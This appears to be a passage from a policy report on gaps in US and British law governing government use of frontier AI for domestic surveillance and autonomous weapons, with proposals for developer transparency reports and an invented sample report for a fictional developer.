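Only rules that the executive wrote for itself name the uses that worry developers, and it can withdraw those rules. The rules it can't change by itself were written before these models existed.

### Surveillance law and what happens after collection

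The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. Judges mostly apply it when a criminal defendant asks them to exclude evidence from a trial. If an agency uses a search only to decide whom to watch or audit, there may never be a trial. People who merely suspect that the government is watching them also have trouble suing. In 1972 the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a suit by civilians who objected to the Army's monitoring of political activity, because they could show no specific harm. In 2013, by the same margin, it rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who couldn't prove that the NSA had collected their messages.

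Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry exposed decades of spying on Americans. The law generally requires agencies to get an order from a special court before they wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, and it makes it a crime for an official to knowingly wiretap without authority. The government must also release the court's significant opinions as far as secrecy allows, and one of these revealed the FBI's search for information on 19,000 campaign donors.

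FISA does well on every test except the second. It controls how agencies acquire communications, and the court approves rules for searching what they collect under the act. Those rules don't cover information from other sources, and using a model to infer people's politics from such information doesn't count as wiretapping.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence work outside FISA, including most collection abroad. It lets agencies gather information about Americans only under procedures approved by the attorney general. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the gist of a secret Justice Department opinion on executive orders. Under that opinion, a president who departs from an order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and doesn't have to publish a new one. If the opinion is right, the published text may not be the rule agencies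 follow.

### The gap for purchased data

Government agencies can legally use purchased data largely because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 doesn't cover data brokers. The act generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without a court order or similar demand. But an app can pass its users' locations to a broker, and the broker can sell them to an agency. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone locations may not limit these purchases, because it dealt with records that the government had forced a phone company to hand over.

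The executive's own rules follow the same logic. Under the Pentagon's manual for its intelligence staff, information is "publicly available" if the public can buy it. In January 2024 the NSA acknowledged, in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released, that it buys records of internet connections made entirely within the United States. A panel advising the director of national intelligence had warned in 2022 that such data could enable blackmail, stalking and harassment. In May 2024 the director's office issued a policy that calls for extra safeguards on the most sensitive purchases, but a later director can drop it without asking Congress.

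If a federal agency used purchased records to grade residents' loyalty, FISA wouldn't apply to the purchase, and the Fourth Amendment might not either. The First Amendment and the Privacy Act would probably forbid the grading. But the Privacy Act makes an exception for records within the scope of "authorized law enforcement activity", and the agency could try to use it by saying it was looking for extremists.

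In 2025, Montana became the first state to close this gap by law, barring its agencies from buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The law doesn't bind federal agencies, and Congress has passed nothing similar.

### Soldiers and police

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The biggest exception is the Insurrection Act, which gives the president broad discretion to decide when unrest justifies sending troops. Courts can review a deployment, but slowly. In September 2025, nearly three months after troops arrived in Los Angeles, a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act there. An appeals court put the ruling on hold within days.

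The act applies to soldiers who make arrests, conduct searches or control crowds. Other statutes let the military give police information it collects during normal operations. If a military analyst uses a model to analyze a city's phone records and sends a list of names to the police, who then make the arrests, the analyst's work may fall outside the act.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

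The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to November 2012, when the deputy defence secretary, Ashton Carter, issued Directive 3000.09. The directive, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) says that three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The phrase about human judgment also allows a commander to assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, because it doesn't require manual control.

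Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Outsiders also can't see how the Pentagon applies its own definition. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review process.

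Congress sees more than the public does because it has attached reporting duties to the directive in three successive defence authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify them in writing within 30 days of any waiver. Each waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, although details can go in a classified annex. But the Pentagon can extend a waiver beyond its original period without telling anyone, as Basumallik and colleagues point out.

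These duties are statutory, so the Pentagon can't drop them by rewriting the directive, but it can change what the directive requires. NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether that left enough time to study the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thought an update made sense because the technology was changing so fast. A developer whose contract relies on the directive should check which version is in force.

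None of this would do much to protect domestic checks on government power. The directive covers how much human judgment goes into an attack, and its requirements for a drone would be the same whether the targets were enemy soldiers or a crowd outside parliament.

### The October 2024 memorandum and its repeal

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on October 24, 2024. An accompanying framework barred national security agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also required them to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. A lawyer could have exploited the word "solely", since an agency can nearly always find a second reason to track somebody. Even so, the list came closer than any other federal rule to covering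 the abuses that a developer should fear from its own government.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum and its "associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, so the list lasted a little over nineteen months.

Under the new memorandum, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban on censorship has some substance, but the ban on surveillance adds little to existing law, because an agency that has authorised itself to buy and analyse residents' records can say this is neither unauthorised nor unlawful. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It also called for a detailed governance policy and a classified annex by September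 3. The policy must include reporting requirements, but the memorandum does not require a new list of forbidden uses.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers the memorandum and an executive order from the same week a sign that the administration has become more careful about AI. Two former officials give separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, since both memoranda hold humans responsible for what AI does, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief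 responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum fails to settle who decides what counts as lawful surveillance.

Klare and Horowitz may be right about the administration's overall attitude to AI, but the loss of the list matters more to a developer deciding whether to drop a limit. If a company had removed its own ban on political profiling in 2025 because federal policy already contained one, neither ban would have been in place by the following summer.

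### Testing and waivers at the Pentagon

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy listed internal safeguards (security approvals, test and evaluation, and contracting) among the "blockers" to adopting AI, and it set up the Barrier Removal Board to waive requirements that aren't in statute. It also made "model objectivity" a main criterion for choosing a model but gave contracting officers no way to judge it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the strategy accepts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

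This impatience responds to a real problem. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) observe in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that armed forces designed their buying procedures for complex hardware. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a process ended. But a board that can waive tests to save time could waive one that would have found a problem, and the officials who want the system are the most likely to ask for a waiver.

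The Pentagon has fewer people to run the tests that remain. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983 so that the officials buying a weapon wouldn't also evaluate it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

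The board cannot change some new testing duties, because Congress put them in the authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then. The act counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That threshold covers a general chatbot but would exclude a separate tool that six cleared employees use to score residents, even though such a tool could do far more damage.

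### The condition of the watchdogs

Inspectors general have lost some of their independence but still do useful work. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had broken the law by dismissing many of them that January without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. The Pentagon's office carried on under an acting head and was still independent enough to publish a report in December 2025 criticising Hegseth, the defence secretary, for sending details of planned air strikes over the messaging app Signal. However, the law lets the secretary stop the office's inquiries into intelligence matters or operational plans if he tells Congress.

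The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in worse condition. This small independent agency reviews counterterrorism programmes and has influenced them before. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA had no proper legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme the next year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the removed members challenged their removal and won in a district court, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Even a full board could not examine a programme unrelated to terrorism, such as the use of AI to pick people for tax audits.

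Congressional committees have the most power because they can demand documents, withhold money and write laws, but they still rely on the Pentagon for information. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between lawmakers and the department. In October 2025, Hegseth ordered most Pentagon staff to get approval from a central office before communicating with Congress. Some oversight also depends on one persistent member. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 1, 2026 to plan for far more advanced AI, including safeguards against its misuse, and in March Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, there was still no public sign at the end of June that the committee existed.

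### Bills and defence provisions in 2026

Congress has tried to write some of the missing rules this year, mostly through the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to Liang, it would require autonomous systems to have a way for a human to intervene or shut them down, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to log failures and near misses, and would bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, which suggests that rules on weapons can attract support from both parties.

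Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival bills by other Democratic senators. The Senate text also does not make clear whether the existing waiver for autonomous weapons would survive. The House version gives the Pentagon a year to update its weapons policy and requires it to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force, but otherwise defers to the Pentagon.

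An amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, dealt with surveillance directly. It listed AI used for domestic "monitoring, identification, tracking, profiling, or predictive analytics" among the risks to address. These terms describe the relevant acts well, but the amendment covers only activities that "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law", and the government could argue that analysing purchased data implicates neither.

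| Measure | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| House defence bill | Update weapons policy within a year and identify responsible commanders | Passed the House in July by 216 votes to 212 |
| Senate defence bill | Detailed rules on autonomous weapons, a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, weaker surveillance terms | Through committee in June; still the committee's text in mid-October |
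| Gillibrand bill | Ban AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced June 2; the Senate committee left this ban out |
| Schiff, Slotkin and Kelly–Subramanyam bills | Various limits on military AI | Introduced; the Senate text includes parts of Kelly–Subramanyam |

The Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* attributes the unusually close vote to the bill's price and the war, so the result is weak evidence of members' views on AI. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the bill was stuck in the Senate. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, and negotiators can change any of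 these provisions before then. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again.

### How Britain regulates bulk data

British law covers much of the purchased data that American law does not. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ generally need a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of records mostly about people of no interest to them, however they got it, including by buying it. Both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the warrant. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little expectation of privacy.

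An MI5 analyst who wanted to find the worshippers at a mosque from purchased phone records would therefore need a warrant covering the dataset and have to justify the search as necessary and proportionate. Inspectors could check the search later, and their office publishes an annual report. People who suspect surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened. Most American cases fail because the people bringing them can't prove this. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had unlawfully kept people's data.

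The British system also has weaknesses. The dataset rules cover the intelligence agencies, but not the police or most of the armed forces. Parliament can repeal the act by a simple majority, and courts can't strike down a statute. The prime minister can also influence what the public learns. Boris Johnson's government held back a parliamentary committee's report on Russian interference until after the December 2019 election.

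Britain relies on internal policy for military AI, much as the United States does. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a November 2024 policy document that gives the British defence ministry's standard as "appropriate human oversight". This is hardly more precise than the American phrase, and ministers can change it.

### The case for leaving limits to public law

The strongest argument for dropping the developer's limits is that a law applies to every supplier at once and stays in force when the government changes suppliers or presidents. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that Anthropic's refusal can't constrain the government for long, because the government will get an unrestricted model from someone else. Rozenshtein, a law professor, also thinks nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then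 decide which missions it could fly.

His example of an unwelcome veto is xAI refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a future president. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises an article in which Daniel Castro likewise argues that limits on military AI should come from law and oversight instead of closed negotiations.

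This is a good argument for legislation, and Rozenshtein uses it to urge Congress to act, but it doesn't support an agency that wants a developer to drop its limits now. By his account, Congress has imposed some reporting duties but no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. An agency that invokes democratic legitimacy is therefore relying on the authority of a legislature that hasn't yet decided the question. The rules the agency can offer are mostly its own policies, which voters influence only through a presidential election every four years.

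The F-35 comparison is persuasive about missions, but no democratic legislature has approved a mission to rank residents by their politics. If Congress ever approved one, a company could reasonably refuse to take part.

Public rules and company rules can also work together. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments should turn their legal duties into precise contract requirements, and that companies need internal procedures to build products that meet those requirements. Goussac and Boulanin similarly want states to publish clear expectations for suppliers. A ministry that sincerely believes the law forbids political profiling can write the ban into its contract without giving anything up.

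### Which limits a developer can drop

A developer can safely leave most decisions about foreign targets and battlefield tactics to public law. Military law already covers them in detail, Congress receives at least some notice of how the Pentagon handles autonomous weapons, and a company is poorly qualified to add rules of its own. If the Senate's provisions survive, a developer could also drop its own terms on nuclear launch, because a statute would then cover that use explicitly and only Congress could change it. In Britain, a developer could rely on the dataset warrants when its customer is an intelligence agency, but not when it is a police force.

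The developer should keep its limits on profiling, ranking or locating a country's own residents by their politics, religion or associations. In the United States, no rule in force passes all five tests for these uses. If the contract allows an equally protective statute to replace these limits, it should also restore them if Congress repeals the statute or the executive waives it.

NSPM-11 makes it harder for a developer to keep any limit. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Disclosing a trained refusal may therefore not be enough, and the developer should also get the agency's written approval before delivery. But an agency that wants to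 profile residents has a strong reason to withhold that approval.

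## Reporting government deployments and opening them to outside scrutiny

Legislators who want to close the gaps in surveillance law first need to know which agencies use frontier models and on what terms. Journalists, judges and voters need much the same information. All of them now rely on company announcements, official inventories and lawsuits, none of which reliably covers the uses that could weaken domestic checks on government power.

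### What companies and agencies publish

Developers tend to announce their government deals and principles but keep most of the contract private. Late on a Friday, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles on domestic surveillance and the use of force. OpenAI has since published only part of the agreement's text.

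The Pentagon has been no more forthcoming about testing. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that after the Pentagon made its four awards in July 2025, a reporter asked how it had checked that the models were safe for military work. An official mentioned "risk management practices" and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity. When he ran the center, he kept sensitive details from reporters but thought he owed the public an account of how his office tested its systems.

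US agencies must also report their uses of AI each year for a public inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies contributed to the latest inventory and classed 445 of its 3,611 uses as "high-impact". Agencies also list their suppliers. Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 uses and Claude for 25, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 54% of the listed uses at the Justice Department and 36% at Homeland Security support law enforcement.

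The totals are less precise than they look. Government Executive puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70%. They probably started from different versions of the 2024 inventory, since the first figure implies about 1,760 uses that year and the second about 2,100. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites a consolidated 2024 inventory with more than 2,000 uses, as well as audits that found agencies' entries incomplete or inaccurate.

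The inventory rules also deliberately exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from reporting anything, and they let other agencies leave out national security uses. When GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it had only 11 inventories to review because the Pentagon is exempt. If Homeland Security used an AI system to grade residents' loyalty and called the work national security, it could leave the system out of its inventory.

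Court records contain far more detail, but they exist only when somebody sues. Most of what the public knows about monitoring on Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's case, and there won't be a similar record for a developer that never has a dispute with the Pentagon.

### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records and sue if the agency doesn't hand them over. The Intercept did both, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, to get more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's four July 2025 contracts. It published its findings in September 2026.

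The documents showed how closely the companies work with the military. Google, for example, agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, thought the documents were the first explicit account of the collaboration. She also said the contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because all four had agreed to refine their models for areas that include "autonomous systems". That inference is weaker, since "autonomous systems" also covers drones that carry supplies or look for mines.

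The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as reasons for redacting the later additions to the contracts. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. That section might have shown whether anyone outside the Pentagon can detect abuse. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, so its absence proves little. The release was also unreliable, because the Pentagon later disowned the file containing the disputed phrase about refusals.

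Developers could lift some of this secrecy themselves. US agencies normally consult a supplier before they release information that it may consider confidential. A developer can tell the agency in writing that it does not object to releasing the clauses on limits and oversight. The agency would then have only the military grounds for withholding them.

A nonprofit also sued in April 2026 to make federal agencies answer its request for records on their dealings with Palantir, according to Setty (2026) in *Federal Agencies Hit With FOIA Suit Over Palantir Records*. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, sued four agencies on September 1 over the government's new system for reviewing frontier models before release. In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group asked for the full text of the review framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. The NSA has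 a key role in testing the models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

An information request can only produce records that an agency has kept. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that AI used for "personal convenience" falls outside the rules on keeping records. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) adds that the guidance offers no single rule for every case. Agencies don't need to archive every official's spelling checks, but an analyst who asked a chatbot which residents might organise a strike could claim that the question was only an aid to their own thinking, and then delete it.

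### Five proposals for outside scrutiny

The first proposal is for developers to publish regular reports on their government customers and the exceptions they have granted, by type. In a markup of OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal AI rules, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology set out what makes safety reports in general usable, and her requirements also suit reports on government sales. A report needs fixed fields, a schedule, a place to file it and someone to settle disputes over redactions. A regulator should also hold the full version to check what the company left out. Under OpenAI's plan as written, the developer would write the report and decide what to withhold.

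Khan considers transparency rules the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could set up fastest, because templates already exist. The developer's contracts contain the information, so a few employees could compile the report in a few weeks. The bigger drawback is that the report might annoy the customer. Many government contracts also restrict what a supplier may disclose, so the developer has to negotiate the right to publish before it signs.

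Legislators could also be notified whenever someone waives a limit. Congress already requires this for waivers of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. LawAI, a legal research group, lists the policy on these waivers among the most important AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. A notice about an exemption from a usage policy could follow the same format.

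The White House memorandum of June 2026 contains a similar duty, but the reports stay inside the executive branch. An agency that should have dropped a company can grant itself a waiver to keep using it for up to a year. The head of the agency must then report the waiver in writing within 30 days to two of the president's advisers. Copying these reports to the intelligence and defence committees would take almost no extra work. A committee controlled by the president's party may not read them, so the minority's staff should receive them at the same time.

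Outside auditors with security clearances could check whether the developer's reports are true. OpenAI's plan calls for an independent audit every year, but Khan points out that this audit would test only whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor of government sales would need to compare the contracts, the exceptions and a sample of the logs. Leicht favors outside evaluators because intelligence agencies will find it harder to claim sole expertise if a capable outside body already does the work.

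Britain has long had a similar post, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The reviewer is usually a practising barrister, has clearance to see secret material, and writes reports that ministers must lay before Parliament. Getting security clearances for the auditors would be harder than funding them. Four auditors at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year, less than 2% of a contract worth $100 million a year.

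Inspectors general need less new law than the auditors do. The Inspector General Act of 1978 already entitles them to records available to their agency, so the practical task is to ensure that the logs exist and that inspectors can open them without asking the officials under investigation. Storing the logs would cost little. If a network handles a million queries a day, and each query and its answer take up 5 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The main expenses are paying investigators and protecting the logs from spies. Because some inspectors general have lost part of their independence, the agreement should also require them to publish how many queries they reviewed and how many they referred for investigation.

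The last proposal is to give staff a protected way to report abuse. Leicht wants whistleblower protection to cover people who work on integrating AI developers with the military. Some already have it under a federal law that protects employees of defence contractors who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about lawbreaking or an abuse of authority connected with a contract. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes political profiling.

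An engineer who sees a ministry grading residents under a contract that allows "any lawful use" may be unsure whether the law protects a complaint, because the ministry's lawyers have approved the work. A developer can remove part of that doubt by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who tells a cleared official about a suspected breach of the usage policy. The developer would have to accept some mistaken complaints, and it can't promise that the government won't revoke the engineer's clearance.

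A sixth measure, now before Congress, would create a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents. The House Armed Services Committee proposed it in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Whether the programme would help depends on what counts as an incident. A model that correctly ranks residents by their politics hasn't malfunctioned, so a programme designed around failures might never record that use.

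### How phone and internet companies report secret orders

Telecom companies have already had to work out how to report secret dealings with a government. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Verizon and AT&T began publishing how many demands for customer data they received from American authorities, as Google had done since 2010. They could easily count ordinary subpoenas and warrants, but they often couldn't admit that they had received any secret orders.

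Google, Microsoft and others went to court over this, and the government agreed in January 2014 to let them publish ranges. Congress wrote a version of the compromise into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A company can choose among four formats, and it gets narrower ranges if it combines more kinds of demand. Suppose that every six months a phone company receives 15 national security letters, which the FBI issues without a judge's approval, and 65 secret court orders.

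| What the company reports | Size of range | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and each type of order separately, twice a year | 1,000 | 0–999 letters; 0–999 orders of each type |
| Letters and all orders separately, twice a year | 500 | 0–499 letters; 0–499 orders |
| Everything combined, twice a year | 250 | 0–249 demands |
| Everything combined, once a year | 100 | 100–199 demands |

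Only the last format reveals that the company received any secret demands, and it doesn't show which kind. The lowest range always starts at zero, so a company that has received none can't say so. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost its appeal in 2023.

These ranges are too wide for AI sales, since a developer might have only three defence contracts. The developer could report "none", "1–4" or "5–9" instead. "None" has to be an option, because readers mainly want to know whether the developer has granted a particular exception to anyone.

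Counting government demands for data by type has proved more useful than counting the total. In 2021 Google published figures for geofence warrants, which police use to request details of every phone near a place at a certain time. It had received 982 from American authorities in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. A new police method had become routine within two years, and an overall count of warrants would have hidden the change. A developer that counted its exceptions for searching residents' records could give a similar warning.

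The reports also have gaps that a developer's would share. Vodafone's first report, in 2014, covered 29 countries and explained that in a few of them the authorities had direct access to its network. Those governments could listen without sending Vodafone a demand, so it had none to count. A developer whose model runs on a ministry's own servers has the same problem. It should report that it can't see how the model is used, because readers could otherwise take a count of zero to mean that there was nothing to report.

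American phone carriers' transparency reports also left out sales through intermediaries. The carriers used to sell customers' locations to other firms, one of which let police look up where a phone was. The New York Times reported in 2018 that a Missouri sheriff had used this service to track a judge. The carriers' reports covered only legal demands, so they didn't include these lookups. For AI, the equivalent is a sale through an integrator such as Palantir.

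### Looking for AI writing in public documents

Outsiders can also look for signs of AI use without anyone's cooperation. In a pilot study presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan searched public government documents for traces of AI writing. They collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, including the Federal Register, a US Army journal and the newspaper of China's army. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were common.

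Pangram, a commercial program that splits a text into passages and estimates which ones an AI wrote, scored each document from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text). In 2021, the average score was close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones.

The highest American scores came from the Army journal *Military Review* (0.10) and DARPA's news (0.08). Both belong to the Pentagon, which doesn't have to contribute to the AI inventory, so the method can detect activity that official disclosure leaves out. White House science policy releases and Federal Register documents on AI showed no sign of such activity. In China the pattern was closer to the reverse, with the internet regulator scoring 0.13 and the science ministry 0.11.

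Some of these averages rest on very few documents. The 2026 sample for DARPA had 13 articles, so one article written entirely by AI would account for nearly all of its score. Outside experts and serving officers write for *Military Review*, and if one of them polishes an essay with AI at home, that reveals little about how the Army works. Detectors also make mistakes, and a writer can evade them by rewording the text. Independent checks of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese are scarce. Pangram also paid for part of the study, which is a reason to repeat it with another detector.

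Even a perfect detector would have a narrow use. It couldn't identify the model, distinguish drafting from editing, or find anything in documents that the government never publishes. If a ministry used AI to score a million residents but wrote its press releases without it, the test would find no AI use. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the test every month on a fixed set of sources to help decide where to send information requests or seek interviews. They warn against accusing anyone based on a single document, and expect some governments to respond by hiding their use of AI.

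### Which facts would help an adversary

Officials can object that reports like these would inform foreign intelligence services as well as voters, since small facts can together reveal a secret. Atkinson and O'Bryan recall that in 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium as its fuel. An enemy could likewise combine a contract date, a supplier's name and a sudden rise in spending to guess at a secret programme.

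This is a good reason to delay and group the figures, but it applies to some facts much more than others. The Pentagon announces its suppliers for classified networks, as MLex's *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* reported. Vincent described officials telling reporters in September how quickly the military was moving its classified work from one developer to others. Anthropic told DefenseScoop in 2025, when asked, that it didn't share model weights. The government and its suppliers evidently consider such facts safe to discuss when it suits them.

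| Fact | Would it help an adversary? | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry is a customer | Hardly, though the name of a small intelligence unit might | Public, with ranges for intelligence units |
| Types of exception granted | Little, as everyone expects a spy agency to analyse foreign intelligence | Public |
| Text of the limits on domestic use | No | Public |
| What the model refuses on the battlefield | Yes, an enemy could exploit a predictable refusal | Cleared auditors and legislators |
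| Whether the developer can see or stop the use | Slightly, as it shows whether an attack on the developer could disrupt the service | Public, by type of customer |
| How the developer tests for domestic abuse | Little | Public, with overall results |
| Weaknesses found in tests | Yes, until someone fixes them | Cleared auditors |
| Filter rules and alert thresholds | Yes, and they would help a dishonest official too | Inspector general |
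| Exact model version and network set-up | Yes, for preparing an attack | Inspector general |
| Prompts, targets and locations | Yes | Inspector general, under seal |
| Number of suspected breaches and their outcomes | Little, after six months | Public |

Most of the facts that voters need concern the country's own residents, and a foreign army gains little from knowing that a model won't rank those residents by religion. Some entries are still open to argument, because a police force might say that publishing the limits on its use of a model would show a terrorist group which searches it can't run. Democracies already publish laws on search warrants, which also show what police can't search.

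The government shouldn't have the final say on what to withhold, since it may mistake embarrassing information for dangerous information. A judge or a national audit office could serve as the outside referee Khan suggests, comparing the public report with the full one and ordering the release of anything withheld without a good reason.

### A model report

The example below is for Calloway AI, an invented developer in the invented country of Arden. It gives ranges instead of exact figures only for defence and intelligence customers, and it appears six months after the period it covers.

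| Item | Calloway AI, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers in Arden | 15 civilian agencies, 3 police forces, 1–4 defence and intelligence agencies |
| Customers abroad | 2 civilian agencies in Brenna, none in Corva |
| Sales through integrators | 2 products; Calloway knows the final users of one |
| Where the models run | Calloway's servers for civilian agencies and police; government servers for some defence work, where Calloway can't see or stop the use |
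| Exceptions to the usage policy | Pathogen research: 2 customers. Foreign intelligence analysis: 1–4. Offensive cyber operations: none |
| Limits with no exceptions | No identifying, ranking or profiling residents by politics, religion or associations (full text attached) |
| Requests to relax a limit | 4 received, 3 granted. Calloway refused to let a police force rank protest organisers |
| Test of the government version | Refused 97 of 100 open requests to grade residents' loyalty, but only 22 of 100 where the purpose was visible only in the data |
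| Who reads the alerts | Calloway on its own servers; the inspector general on government servers |
| Suspected breaches | 3. Two were mistakes. Calloway suspended one police account for nine days |
| Notices to legislators | Sent for all 3 relaxed limits |
| Outside audit | Covered civilian and police contracts. The defence ministry has not admitted the auditors |
| Concerns raised by staff | 5, of which Calloway passed 1 to the inspector general |
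| Withheld | Names of defence customers and two test results. Arden's audit office holds the full report |

Arden's legislators could act on this within a week. They could ask the defence minister why the auditors don't have access, and ask the police to say who requested a ranking of protest organisers. They could also question Calloway about its test result, since an official who wanted to grade residents' loyalty would be unlikely to ask openly.
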